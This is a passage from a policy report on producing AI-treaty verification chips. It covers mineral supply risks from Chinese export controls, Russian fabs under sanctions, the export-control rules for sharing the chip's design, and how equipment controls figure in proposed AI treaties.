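| Germanium | $1,294 | $1,392 | $1,991 | $4,100 | +217% |
| Antimony | $14 | $12 | $23 | $55 | +305% |
| Tungsten | $35 | $33 | $32 | $48 | +38% |

China controls gallium more completely than any other metal, but gallium's price rose least. American demand is tiny, and manufacturers recover a lot of gallium from their own scrap. The price of tungsten ore roughly doubled between the start and end of 2025, a rise that isn't visible in the annual averages.

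Governments outside China are paying for new supply. AlCircle's *US gallium strategy* describes a US-backed project at Alcoa's Wagerup alumina refinery in Western Australia, where Alcoa has planned for about 100 tonnes of gallium a year, five times American consumption. Schnebele lists other proposed projects in Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and a demonstration plant in Louisiana with $29.9 million of US government money. Kazakhstan has opened a large tungsten mine, and American companies have started mining antimony in Montana and building a mine in Idaho. Without such support, a metal like gallium is a risky investment because the market is small and dominated by a low-cost producer. China could lift its controls, let the price fall and put the new plants out of business.

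### How much gallium and germanium the chip needs

An ordinary logic chip consists of doped silicon, copper wires and insulating films. None of this requires gallium, and the simplest processes don't need germanium either.

Some chipmakers use germanium to make transistors faster. Atoms in a germanium crystal are about 4% further apart than those in a silicon crystal. If a fab etches small pits on either side of a transistor and fills them with a mixture of silicon and germanium, the larger crystal squeezes the silicon between them. Positive charges then move through the silicon more easily, so the transistor can switch faster. Intel introduced this technique at its 90 nm node in 2003. High-performance processes at 65 nm and 28 nm often use it, but low-power 65 nm processes generally don't. A security chip doesn't need such fast transistors.

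If a party did choose a process with strained transistors, it would still need very little germanium. Suppose the pits cover a tenth of the wafer and are 100 nm deep, and the mixture contains 1.5 grams of germanium per cubic centimetre, which corresponds to about one atom in four. The amount on each 300 mm wafer is then:

707 cm² × 0.1 × 0.00001 cm × 1.5 g/cm³ ≈ 0.001 g

The 4,200 wafers in the example order would contain about 4.5 grams of germanium. A fab wastes most of the germanium gas it feeds into a deposition tool. If only 1% of the germanium stayed on the wafers, the fab would need about 450 grams, worth around $1,800 at the metal's average 2025 price. High-purity gas costs more, but even at ten times that price, the germanium would add less than a fifth of a cent to the cost of each chip.

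Fabs may also fire germanium ions into the wafer to break up its crystal structure before adding other atoms, which would add less than half a gram of germanium to the whole order. Some foundries offer silicon-germanium transistors for radio circuits. The German institute IHP includes them in the 130 nm process used for the Basilisk processor, but a purely digital chip can leave them out.

Both metals matter more in the equipment around the chip. Many short-range optical links use gallium arsenide lasers, and gallium nitride allows compact, efficient power converters. The core of optical fibre contains a little germanium, and germanium lenses focus infrared light in thermal cameras, which might be used to monitor a sealed enclosure. The table gives rough upper estimates for 10 million devices, assuming manufacturers use ten times as much gallium as ends up in the finished parts.

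| Part | Assumption for each device | Metal needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strained transistors | One verification chip | 0.45 kg of germanium |
| Optical fibre | 20 metres, at 0.1 grams per kilometre | 20 kg of germanium |
| Optical transceiver | Eight lasers and eight light detectors | 40 kg of gallium |
| Power converter | One small gallium nitride transistor | 15 kg of gallium |

The gallium totals 55 kg, about 0.3% of annual American consumption, and the germanium is less than 0.1% of American imports. Most verification devices would need less. The example chip uses slow electrical connections, silicon parts can handle its power supply, and an AI data centre has optical links whether or not anyone monitors them.

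Inspectors also use gallium. Laboratories often cut into sample chips with a beam of gallium ions to photograph the layers inside. Each ion source holds only a tiny amount, and some machines use xenon instead.

China's gallium and germanium controls would therefore not stop or noticeably delay production of the example chip. At worst, they would slightly raise the cost of some parts around it.

### Tungsten

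Tungsten affects the chip more directly, because fabs use it to fill the contact holes that connect the transistors to the first layer of wiring. They deposit the metal from tungsten hexafluoride gas, then polish the excess off the wafer's surface. A fab making 65 nm chips has no established substitute that it could adopt quickly.

China produced 67,000 of the 85,000 tonnes of tungsten mined worldwide in 2025, according to Saloum. That December it said only 15 firms could export the metal in 2026 and 2027, Industrial Info reports, and in early 2026 it restricted dual-use exports to Japan, including tungsten products. Japan was a major producer of the gas, but it has almost no tungsten of its own.

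In April 2026, Japan's tungsten imports from China were 50% below their 2025 monthly average, according to a Nikkei Asia figure cited by the newsletter Global Semi Research. The newsletter itself describes the change more dramatically, saying that Japanese gas makers lost access to tungsten powder "almost overnight". Kanto Denka, one of the two main Japanese producers, also had a fire at its Shibukawa plant in August 2025. So the Chinese controls were probably an important cause of the shortage, but not the only one.

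In spring 2026, Kanto Denka and the other producer, Central Glass, warned South Korean customers that supplies of tungsten hexafluoride might fail. TrendForce (2026) names Samsung and DB HiTek, a foundry that specialises in mature chips. 赵 (2026) reported in *日本两厂7月停产在即，芯片制造关键气体六氟化钨价格暴涨200%* that both Japanese companies were expected to stop making the gas permanently from July. Together they could make 2,000 to 2,200 tonnes a year, about a quarter of world supply. By June the price had tripled from a year earlier, to more than 1,700 yuan ($251) per kilogram, according to the South China Morning Post.

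However, fabs could still get tungsten hexafluoride in mid-July, according to *China's Tungsten Controls Expose a Semiconductor Chokepoint* (Bazilian, Matisek and Owens, 2026). Bazilian and his colleagues are more worried about the 18 to 24 months they estimate it takes to approve a new source. In September, *Tungsten hexafluoride supply chain alerts as Peric expands* (Liu, 2026) described rapidly growing demand from memory makers and an expansion by Peric, a Chinese producer. If Chinese companies replace the lost Japanese output, foreign fabs could end up depending on China for the finished gas as well as the metal.

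The example order needs very little tungsten. A tungsten film 300 nm thick weighs about 0.4 grams on a 300 mm wafer. If a third of the gas reacts, the fab uses about 2 grams of gas per wafer, or 8.4 kg for all 4,200 wafers. That much gas would cost around $2,100 at the June 2026 price and is about a millionth of annual world production. The example chip needs one round of tungsten deposition, compared with roughly 200 for a wafer of 200-layer flash memory.

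A 130 nm version would need more tungsten if its wiring were aluminium, because fabs usually also use tungsten to join aluminium layers. Six deposition steps on 29,000 smaller wafers would use about 150 kg of gas, which would cost roughly $39,000, or less than half a cent per chip.

The most serious mineral risk to the chip itself is a complete loss of tungsten gas, which would stop production. But an American or allied government could easily secure 8 kg from South Korean suppliers or by taking a small share of a larger fab's stock. A more likely problem is that the chosen fab loses its usual supplier and is delayed some weeks or months while it tests another company's gas. The fab could avoid this delay by approving two suppliers before production starts.

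### Antimony

Antimony can serve as a dopant, but most 65 nm logic processes use phosphorus and arsenic instead. Antimony is more likely to be in the chip's package, because some of the black plastics moulded around chips contain antimony trioxide as a flame retardant. Some circuit boards contain it too.

If each package contained 0.3 grams of plastic with 2% antimony trioxide, 10 million packages would need about 50 kg of antimony. That would cost less than $3,000 at the 2025 average price, even after the fourfold rise since 2022. Packaging companies can also buy plastics with other flame retardants, which many of their customers already prefer for environmental reasons. China's antimony controls would add a trivial amount to the cost of the chip and shouldn't delay its production.

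### Rare earths in the fab

The rare earths are a group of 17 metals with similar chemistry. The verification chip contains essentially none of them, but the machines that make it do. Scanners use powerful magnetic motors to move wafers, and many of the robots and pumps in a fab use similar motors. These motors often contain neodymium magnets, with dysprosium or terbium added to help the magnets keep their strength when hot.

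China has required export licences for dysprosium, terbium and five other rare earths since April 2025, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the truce did not suspend this system. A magnet in a scanner can last as long as the machine, so a magnet shortage should have little effect on a fab that already has its tools. A shortage could delay new tools, and it would affect ASML and Tokyo Electron as well as American toolmakers.

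Yttrium, another of the seven metals, could cause trouble sooner. Toolmakers coat parts inside etching machines with yttrium oxide because plasma erodes it slowly. A layer 0.2 mm thick takes about a kilogram per square metre, so a small line with ten etching chambers that replaced its coated parts four times a year would use around 40 kg a year. Buyers outside China reported serious yttrium shortages in late 2025, so a government might have to intervene to get even that much.

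Without yttrium-coated parts, a fab could go back to aluminium oxide, which older etching machines used. It wears out faster and sheds more particles, so the fab would stop for cleaning more often and lose more chips to defects. That would be manageable at 65 nm with only a few days' worth of wafers to make, so the yttrium controls could delay the order and raise its cost but shouldn't prevent it. Fabs also polish wafers with cerium oxide, which China has not included in any of its rare-earth lists.

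#### The October 2025 rules

On 9 October 2025, China announced much broader controls. It added holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium to the licensing list, and for the first time claimed control over some rare-earth goods that foreign companies made outside China. A foreign exporter would have needed a Chinese licence for specified goods, such as certain magnets, if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. The rules could also cover foreign-made items produced using Chinese processing technology.

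China's rule closely resembles US controls on foreign-made chip equipment, but its threshold is far stricter than the American 25%. A German magnet maker could have needed approval from China's commerce ministry to supply a Dutch toolmaker.

Such a rule would have been difficult to follow. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Rare Earths* (2026) notes that rare-earth products the United States imports from Estonia, Japan and Malaysia come from raw materials produced in Australia, China and elsewhere. Once a refinery has mixed material from different mines, a magnet maker may not know how much of it was Chinese.

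The rules treated advanced and mature chips differently, much as the American rules do. The ministry planned to review applications case by case if the buyer would use the goods for logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory with at least 256 layers, or the tools and materials to make them. A 65 nm or 28 nm verification chip would not have triggered that review. Its makers might still have waited longer for tools and spare parts, since a toolmaker often uses the same magnets in machines for advanced and mature chips.

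China suspended these measures in November 2025, before the requirements for foreign companies were due to take full effect. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six suspended announcements, which also deal with batteries and superhard materials. If the rules returned in January 2027, they could delay new equipment and some replacement parts, but a fab with working tools could still make the example order.

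### Nexperia and the supply of simple chips

China has restricted finished mature chips as well as raw materials. Nexperia, a Dutch company, makes more than 100 billion diodes, transistors and other simple components a year. It processes many of its wafers in Hamburg and Manchester but sends about 70% of its output to China for packaging. BIS put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024.

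BIS's rule on half-owned companies, issued on 29 September 2025, would have extended Wingtech's listing to Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency law to take control of major decisions at Nexperia, citing fears that its technology and production would move to China. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's chief executive, Wingtech's founder. On 4 October, China's commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese operations from exporting finished components.

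Within weeks, carmakers ran short of parts that often cost a few cents each. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and reduced it in the United States and Canada. China began to exempt exports for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. By then, Nexperia's European side had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant, so supplies remained unreliable.

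A verification chip would need parts like these on its circuit board to keep its voltage steady and protect it from electrical surges. If each device used 20, the example order would need 200 million, or about 0.2% of Nexperia's annual output. A repeat of the dispute could delay the devices by months if the designers had approved only one supplier. Several American, European and Japanese companies make equivalents, so the parties could avoid most of the risk at little extra cost by designing the board to accept any of them and buying the parts early.

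Nexperia depends on Chinese packaging, and any country with fabs but few packaging plants could be vulnerable in the same way. An American party that made its wafers at home and sent them to Asia for packaging could lose access to the finished chips. The example chip is small and needs only an ordinary package, so even a modest domestic packaging line could finish 10 million in a year.

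## Russia as a test of near-total controls

China can still legally buy most of the equipment for a 65 nm fab, but Russia mostly cannot. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others have restricted exports of both mature and advanced chipmaking technology to Russia. Russian fabs have lost legal access to dry scanners, their parts and their makers' engineers, all of which an ordinary Chinese fab can usually still get.

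Russian fabs have kept producing simple chips despite export controls, mostly on foreign tools. Russia is therefore the best real example of chipmaking under near-total controls, although China has not joined them and could still supply some equipment.

### What Russian fabs make

Mikron, in the Moscow district of Zelenograd, is Russia's largest chipmaker. In 2024 it made chips at 180 to 90 nm and planned to begin mass production at 65 nm by 2028, according to www1.ru's *«Микрон» может начать производство микрочипов топологии 65 нм* (2024). TrendForce lists 65 nm among Mikron's existing processes, but the 2028 target makes that doubtful.

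Mikron's technology came partly from abroad. Evertiq's *Mikron buys licensce from ST to make EEPROMs* describes a deal with the European chipmaker STMicroelectronics for Mikron to copy a 180 nm fab running 1,500 to 2,000 wafers a month. In April 2022, Mikron planned to double its capacity to 6,000 wafers a month by 2025 and to buy used equipment for the new lines (ICT.Moscow's *Mikron Plans to Increase Production of Silicon Wafers for Chips by 2025* (2022)). It may struggle to pay for further expansion, since *Чипмейкер №1 заложил недвижимость и оборудование* (2026), from the Russian technology site CNews, reports that Mikron made a loss in 2025 and has pledged property and equipment against loans of more than 11.6 billion roubles.

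A second company, NM-Tech, is rebuilding the Zelenograd fab of Angstrem-T, which went bankrupt. NM-Tech claims to have mastered 250 nm and 130 nm production and is developing a 90 nm process. *В России запустят крупную фабрику мощностью 15 тыс. пластин в месяц* (Dexter, 2026) gives the fab's planned capacity in 2028 as 15,000 wafers a month, but CNews notes that an earlier government document gave it as 3,000.

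NM-Tech discloses little about its projects, but a public register of the assets it has pledged to lenders lists some of its tools. CNews found ASML PAS5500 lithography machines using 248 and 365 nm light, Tokyo Electron machines for coating wafers with photoresist, and etching and deposition tools from Applied Materials. The PAS5500 range dates from the 1990s. With a numerical aperture of 0.7, a 248 nm machine would need a *k*₁ of 0.48 to print the wiring of a 130 nm chip and 0.34 for a 90 nm chip. A *k*₁ of 0.34 is demanding for old equipment, which may be one reason the 90 nm process isn't ready.

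Russia's total output is small. Konstantin Lapotko, a project manager at SNDGLOBAL, estimates that Russian fabs run about 8,000 wafers a month at 90 nm and larger nodes, while Russian customers need about 30,000. Dexter gives both figures in 200 mm wafers. This is one person's estimate, but it is consistent with Mikron's stated capacity.

Russian designers used to have their more advanced chips made abroad. For example, the Taiwanese foundry TSMC produced Elbrus processors for the Moscow company MCST. After the invasion, Taiwan restricted supplies of advanced chips to Russia and Belarus, according to 3DTested's *Russia on track to manufacture 28nm chips in domestic fabs by 2030*. Losing foreign foundries matters much less for a verification chip, which Russia would want to make at home anyway.

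### Russian lithography machines

The state-backed Zelenograd Nanotechnology Centre (ZNTC) is developing lithography machines with the Belarusian company Planar. Their most advanced machine ready for sale prints 350 nm chips, which leading chipmakers introduced in the mid-1990s.

ZNTC completed development of the 350 nm machine in March 2025, according to Notebookcheck, and signed a supply contract that September with a company in Mikron's parent group, Element. Dexter reported in September 2026 that the first production unit would go to another customer, Mapper, in December and the next to the Element company. Mapper makes microscopic mechanical parts from silicon and processes at most 5,000 wafers a year, so the first delivery would do little for Russian processor production.

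The 130 nm machine is more important for a verification chip. The Russian industry ministry ordered it in December 2021 for 5.55 billion roubles. The third stage of the project was due in March 2026, but the ministry did not accept it until 7 August. Dexter (2026), in *Создателя российского литографа на 130 нм оштрафовали на 139 млн рублей*, reports that ZNTC's head blamed the delay on difficulties with foreign suppliers caused by EU sanctions. The ministry still demanded 139 million roubles.

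That stage produced two prototype 193 nm lasers, a set of masks and a bench for testing lenses. CNews also describes a prototype stepper, a machine that exposes one area of the wafer at a time before moving to the next. In September, industry minister Anton Alikhanov said acceptance tests would start in the autumn and finish by the end of the year (РИА Новости's *Алиханов рассказал о разработке российского литографа на 130 нанометров* (2026)). But in mid-November ZNTC still had to set up the prototype laser and the machine, so the 31 December deadline looks tight.

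ZNTC hopes to begin regular deliveries of 130 nm machines in 2027. Its 350 nm machine takes about 18 months to build after the customer pays a deposit. If the 130 nm machine takes as long, one ordered in January 2027 would arrive in mid-2028, unless ZNTC starts building before it has a buyer.

Plans beyond 130 nm are much less certain:

| Goal | Target dates | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
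| 350 nm lithography machine | First production unit in December 2026 | Developed, with delivery due |
| 130 nm lithography machine | Project complete by end of 2026, regular deliveries from 2027 | Prototype |
| 90 nm lithography machine | None announced | Specification written, contractor not yet chosen in September |
| 65 nm chip production | 2026, later 2028 | Planned |
| 28 nm chip production | 2027, later 2028–2030 | Planned |
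| 14 nm chip production | 2030, later a fab completed by 2036 | Planned |

TrendForce gives the earlier targets for the last three rows. MCST's deputy director gave the newer 28 nm dates, and the 2036 date comes from an industry strategy document seen by CNews. *В России планируют производство 28-нанометровых чипов* (Dexter, 2026) describes a plant that would start at 55–40 nm and reach 28 nm five years later. Given how far the targets have already moved, a treaty should not depend on Russia having a 65 nm process by 2028.

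The Russian Academy of Sciences has an even more ambitious plan for extreme-ultraviolet machines using 11.2 nm light. The first, scheduled for 2026–2028, is supposed to support 40 nm production. But 3DTested's *Russia outlines EUV litho chipmaking tool roadmap through 2037* lists that machine's exposure field as at most 3 mm by 3 mm. The 5 mm by 5 mm example chip would not fit, so the machine would have to print it in several precisely joined pieces.

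### Software, spare parts and materials

Western design-software companies have left the Russian market. Their departure matters less at 130 nm than at finer nodes because open-source tools can lay out a comparable chip. Russian engineers may also still be using old copies of commercial programs.

Design work has continued in some form. The closest Russian equivalent of a verification chip is the NMT32 Smart, a protected microcontroller based on the open RISC-V standard, which NM-Tech's fab is expected to make. ZNTC has also packaged trial batches of chips from MCST, Milandr and other Russian developers, according to www1.ru (2026). These examples don't show which software the designers used or whether they finished the designs before 2022. Notebookcheck lists a shortage of software talent as one of the main obstacles to Russia's 28 nm plans.

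Much of the equipment was already old when the controls began. Angstrem-T had bought some of its tools second-hand from the American chipmaker AMD. Dexter notes that NM-Tech now has to restore and modernise them and keep them supplied with spare parts. Chinese toolmakers could supply some replacements, particularly for etching, deposition and cleaning.

Russian fabs have survived for more than four years, which suggests that losing vendor support does not quickly stop mature production. This is weaker evidence about modern immersion scanners, because Russian fabs use older, simpler machines that are sold second-hand. Keeping a line running doesn't guarantee good chips. Experts told CNews that NM-Tech's success would depend on consistent quality and on servicing its imported tools.

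Materials are another weakness. Deputy prime minister Denis Manturov said Russia had learned to make about 60 critical materials and chemicals in three years (Dexter, 2026, *Россия и Белоруссия совместно создали литограф для производства 130-нанометровых чипов*), but that figure doesn't measure the quality of the materials or how much Russian factories can produce. In 2024, Russia still did not make the 300 mm wafers that Mikron would need for its planned 65 nm production, but it could make a 130 nm chip on 200 mm wafers.

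Russia may soon be able to make the masks itself. Manturov said a mask centre in Zelenograd was nearly complete, and in July 2026 CNews reported on a Russian electron-beam machine for writing masks, rated at 150 nm. Lithography machines usually shrink the mask's pattern to a quarter of its size, so a 130 nm line on the wafer is 520 nm wide on the mask. The machine should be fine enough for a 130 nm chip if its rating refers to features on the mask, but it falls slightly short if the rating refers to features on the wafer.

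### What Russia could make for a treaty

Russia could most plausibly make the chip at 130 nm today. It may also be able to make a 90 nm version, since Mikron has a 90 nm process, but it has no demonstrated route to the 65 nm version. The minimum 130 nm design is 60 mm². A 90 nm version would be roughly half that, or 30 mm², because its tightest wires are about 30% closer together in both directions.

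The table compares the original assumption of 0.5 defects per square centimetre with a much worse line with two. The last column uses Lapotko's estimate of 8,000 wafers a month for the whole country.

| Version | Defects per cm² | Good chips per wafer | Wafers for 10 million chips | Months of Russian output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | 0.5 | 345 | 29,000 | 3.6 |
| 130 nm | 2 | 140 | 71,000 | 9 |
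| 90 nm | 0.5 | 830 | 12,000 | 1.5 |
| 90 nm | 2 | 530 | 19,000 | 2.4 |

An order that would take a mid-sized Chinese fab a few days could therefore occupy every Russian fab for months. Russia already makes far fewer chips than its customers want, so the government would have to take capacity away from other products, probably including military ones.

Spreading the order over five years would make it manageable. At the lower defect rate, the 130 nm version would then take 5,800 wafers a year, or about 6% of Russian output. Russia might also need far fewer than 10 million chips. If it wanted its own chip only in data centres on its territory, a fleet of 200,000 AI chips would need 200,000 verification chips. Those would take about 580 wafers, or two to three days of national output.

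Packaging could take longer than making the wafers. ZNTC designed its new packaging line for up to 100,000 chips a month, so 10 million would take more than eight years. Mikron opened lines for plastic packages and chip modules in 2024, according to Technopolis Moscow, the economic zone where it operates. Mikron's lines may suit a small security chip better, but Russia would need to show that they can handle the volume.

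The main imports would be spare parts for lithography and etching machines, and any photoresist or other chemicals that Russia can't make to the required standard. The quantities are small. If a 130 nm chip needs 25 exposures and each uses 1.3 millilitres of resist per wafer, 29,000 wafers would need about 940 litres. A treaty partner could easily supply that amount under a licence, and a smuggler probably could too.

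#### Using only Russian lithography machines

Russia's own machines could eventually print the 130 nm version. If one new stepper printed eight of the 25 layers and two 350 nm machines printed the rest, all at the 350 nm machine's stated speed of 43 wafers an hour, they could finish 29,000 wafers in about eight months of continuous running, or two years running a third of the time. All three machines would have to align their patterns accurately with one another, which nobody has yet demonstrated. The fab would still depend on foreign tools for the other steps.

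If the stepper failed, Russia could consider a 350 nm chip. With the software on a separate flash chip, the remaining circuits would take up about 30 mm² at 130 nm and roughly 220 mm² at 350 nm. Each wafer would then yield about 39 good chips. Making ten million chips would take around 260,000 wafers, or nearly three years of all Russian production, but making 200,000 would take about 5,200 wafers. The chip would also be slow and use much more power, so this makes sense only for a small number of devices with modest tasks.

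Russia's participation could therefore depend on the choice of node. If a treaty required every party to use the same 65 nm layout, Russia would have to trust a foreign fab. If the parties agreed only on the circuit code, Russia could make a larger and slower 130 nm version.

### Other heavily sanctioned states

Russia had advantages that other sanctioned states may lack. Its fabs had bought foreign tools and licensed a foreign process before the controls tightened, and they had engineers who knew how to use both. The state is also paying for the fabs' expansion. NM-Tech received a credit line of 116.4 billion roubles in August 2023. Even with that money, an existing building and some of the machines, it does not expect to reach full capacity until 2028.

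A country without a working fab would have to obtain a complete set of tools, not just replacement parts. That would be much harder to hide and would require experienced staff from abroad. Russia's record is therefore weak evidence about whether Iran or North Korea, for example, could build a 130 nm line under sanctions. It is better evidence about how a country that already has such a line would fare if it lost outside support. China would be in a much stronger position than Russia was, because it has many more machines and its own suppliers of most types of tool.

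Some of Russia's experience would still apply to a state starting from nothing. It could look for old 200 mm equipment, which is simpler to maintain than modern tools, and choose a design that needs few wafers. If it could not make a chip, it could use devices that pair chips from two rival blocs.

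## Sharing the design lawfully and writing an exemption into a treaty

Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods, so a state that owns every machine needed to make a verification chip may still be unable to help design it. An American engineer, for example, may need a licence just to explain part of a circuit to a Chinese colleague. Rival states working on one chip would also have to exchange code, layouts and test equipment. Under present US rules they could do much of this freely if they published the design, but a treaty may need to exempt the parts that stay confidential.

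### When a conversation counts as an export

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that foreigner's country. The release can be spoken or written, and showing a visitor a machine also counts if the visitor can learn controlled technology by looking at it. Meeting in Geneva instead would not avoid these controls, because releasing American technology to a Chinese engineer there is a deemed reexport to China.

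Most know-how for designing ordinary mature chips falls under entry 3E991, which BIS normally lets companies share with China without a licence (the 2025 software cutoff was an exception). Cryptographic know-how, which a verification chip needs throughout, falls under stricter entries. Even simple technology needs a licence if the recipient is on the Entity List, and often if the recipient is a military user.

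The restriction on military users could be a serious problem, because China would probably want its military or intelligence cryptographers to examine the design. US rules also limit how American citizens and companies may support foreign military-intelligence agencies. A private American engineer could therefore need permission to help those cryptographers, even if the information was already public.

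The State Department controls military technology separately and generally bars its export to China, so the American team would have to keep military anti-tamper designs out of the chip, even if they were the best available.

### Publishing the design

BIS stops controlling most information once anyone can obtain it and pass it on without restriction. Posting it on a public website is enough. Listed companies can then use it too, because it is no longer subject to the rules. Authors who intend to make a draft public can also send it to foreign co-authors first.

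eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* keeps encryption software under export control even after publication unless the source code meets extra conditions. These conditions are now light, because since 2021 publishers have had to notify BIS and the National Security Agency only if the code uses non-standard cryptography. It isn't clear whether code describing a chip counts as software or technology, but publishing it and sending any required notice should cover both cases.

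The example chip is based on OpenTitan's Earl Grey, whose code is already public, so the parties would mainly need to publish their changes. Publishing them also makes sense for security. Aarne and Petrie point out that the most important potential attackers are the treaty's own members, who would know how the system worked anyway. Secrecy would mostly keep out independent researchers who might find flaws.

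BIS has another exclusion for fundamental research, but it is less useful here. Researchers lose it if they accept national security limits on publication, as engineers on a treaty project might have to. It also doesn't cover controlled technology that someone gives them to start the research.

Standards work is a better fit. After BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, American companies stopped sharing information in some standards meetings because listed companies might be present. Within a week of the listing, BIS issued a temporary licence for work on 5G standards, but it did not settle on a broader solution until 2024. Low-level technology and certain cryptographic technology now fall outside its rules when someone releases them to develop or apply a standard that is already public or that the participants intend to publish (BIS, 2024).

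The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* sets out the same conditions for open-source developers. The exclusion also covers checking whether products conform to a standard. A treaty body could therefore write the chip's specification as a public standard, and its engineers could plausibly discuss test results under the exclusion. To show why such work matters, BIS cites the UN aviation agency, where American and Russian regulators set safety standards together.

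### Layouts, masks and test equipment

The layouts are harder to publish than the code. To check sample chips, each side would need the other fab's layout and parts of its process design kit (PDK), which is usually confidential. Memory or fuse designs from outside suppliers could add restrictions.

The parties could avoid much of this by choosing fabs with public kits, such as SkyWater in the United States and ICsprout in China. Each side could then publish its layout, except for any confidential memory or fuse blocks.

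Unpublished American cryptography would cause more trouble. If a Chinese company combines it with its own encryption technology, US law still covers the result, however small the American share. Passing the design to another Chinese company then counts as an "in-country transfer", which needs a US licence if the recipient is a listed foundry such as SMIC.

The table shows how these rules would probably apply to a 65 nm chip made by the United States and China.

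| Step | Main US restriction | Simplest way to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers meet | Deemed exports | Discuss public material or a standard intended for publication |
| Circuit code changes hands | Encryption controls | Publish the code |
| Inspectors receive a layout and PDK | Technology controls, stricter for listed firms and military users | Use a public kit or get a licence |
| A foundry receives mask data | Entity List, if the data contain controlled American technology | Use published American code or an unlisted foundry |
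| A laboratory receives test equipment | Equipment thresholds, listed firms and military users | Use an unlisted civilian laboratory and ordinary equipment |
| Data centres receive the other side's chips | Encryption controls and listed buyers | Use an existing licence exception or get a licence |

The foreign direct product rule could also cause a problem with Huawei, which makes many of China's AI processors. A Chinese verification chip made with American tools and fitted to a Huawei server could need a US licence, even if the treaty required the chip. China would probably ignore that requirement, but an American company helping with the project would have to comply with it.

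BIS can approve sales of certain encryption products to foreign government users under an arrangement that it says lasts four years. A similar arrangement could cover repeated deliveries of finished verification chips without a new application each time.

### Chinese and European technology controls

China could also block the exchange. Its catalogue of restricted technologies, as revised in 2020, includes the design of cryptographic chips, so a Chinese team might need approval to share unpublished work. China's ban on dual-use exports to American military users could also stop the Pentagon from examining that work.

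Individual companies face separate restrictions. In April 2025, China banned dual-use exports to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry suspended the ban for another two months from 10 November 2026. Exporters still have to apply for a licence for each of these buyers.

EU rules restrict conversations less. The EU controls cryptographic technology sent outside its territory, including by email, but has no general deemed-export rule. A Dutch engineer could explain a circuit to a Chinese colleague in Amsterdam but could need a licence to email the same explanation to Beijing. Information in the public domain is generally exempt.

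Dutch controls on chipmaking equipment also cover software and technology for the listed scanners, so they would matter if the parties asked ASML to modify an immersion scanner for treaty production. These controls would not affect similar work on a dry scanner, which is another advantage of a 65 nm design.

### Getting permission for the rest

The parties would need permission for anything they couldn't publish. The table compares the options under American law. China, the Netherlands and Japan would still have to approve exports under their own laws.

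| Route | Who has to agree | Likely time | How it could end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the design | Its owners and their governments | Days | Earlier releases can't be recalled, but BIS could change the rule for later ones |
| Individual licences | BIS, with other departments reviewing | Months | BIS can revoke them |
| Licence exception | BIS, after consulting other departments | Weeks to months | BIS can change the rule |
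| General licence for the programme | BIS, after consulting other departments | Days to months | It can expire or BIS can withdraw it |
| Treaty with implementing law | Two-thirds of voting senators for the treaty, and Congress and the president for the law | Years | The United States could withdraw from the treaty or Congress could repeal the law |

Individual licences suit a few shipments of test equipment but not years of daily exchanges between engineers. A licence exception would be easier to use, and BIS already has one for certain shipments to the international bodies that inspect nuclear and chemical facilities. BIS could write a similar one for an AI verification body. The existing exception wouldn't cover equipment going to a national fab, and listed companies normally can't use licence exceptions unless their entries allow it.

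A general licence for the verification programme would probably be the best first step. BIS could name the participating companies, laboratories and fabs, including any listed ones, and specify what they may exchange. BIS issued a temporary general licence for Huawei quickly but let it expire in August 2020, so a programme that relied on such a licence could lose it.

BIS can change its rules quickly because the law exempts it from the usual requirement to seek public comment first. In November 2026 it filed a rule on advanced chips and remote access that took effect three days later, as Morrison Foerster notes. That month it also extended its suspension of the rule on companies at least half-owned by listed ones. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. A fab with a listed owner could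 therefore receive an item without a licence in December and need one a few weeks later.

A law would be more durable but much slower. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, and Congress didn't pass the American implementing law until October 1998. An AI treaty would probably need interim licences while lawmakers worked on a permanent exemption.

The MATCH Act could remove some of the flexibility that BIS has now. If Congress required BIS to deny licences for certain fabs, BIS could not make an exception for a treaty until Congress changed the law. A presumption of denial would leave BIS some room to approve unusual cases. Lawmakers could avoid the problem by adding a waiver for equipment, parts and servicing needed under a verification agreement. Adding the waiver before the bill passed would be easier than negotiating it during a crisis.

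### Equipment controls inside AI treaties

Some proposals for AI treaties would keep or extend export controls on chipmaking equipment. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that shared controls make chip production easier to monitor because fewer countries have to take part. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes restricting the equipment and materials used to make advanced chips, including silicon wafers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would build a "Secure Chips Agreement" on existing controls, including those on design software.

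Fab inspections and export controls on fab equipment are less common in treaty proposals than chip tracking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds inspections in three and export controls in two. The export control count is slightly too low because it omits Scher and Thiergart's proposal, which is one of the eight and includes such controls.

The most detailed version is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An executive council, initially the United States and China, would run the proposed treaty. Members could buy equipment for making AI chips only if the council agreed unanimously, after considering whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Non-members would be refused by default.

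If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book on the dangers of superintelligence, explains why a version of this draft is stricter about equipment than about AI chips. An AI chip is useful for only a few years, but a fab can keep producing new ones. A country could join the treaty, build up its chip industry with imported tools and then withdraw. Limiting sales to members also gives other countries a reason to join.

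Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would let members trade freely in equipment for "advanced" chips that are not AI chips. It defines advanced as 28 nm or finer, so a 65 nm verification chip falls outside even that category. On paper, the draft therefore allows members to make one.

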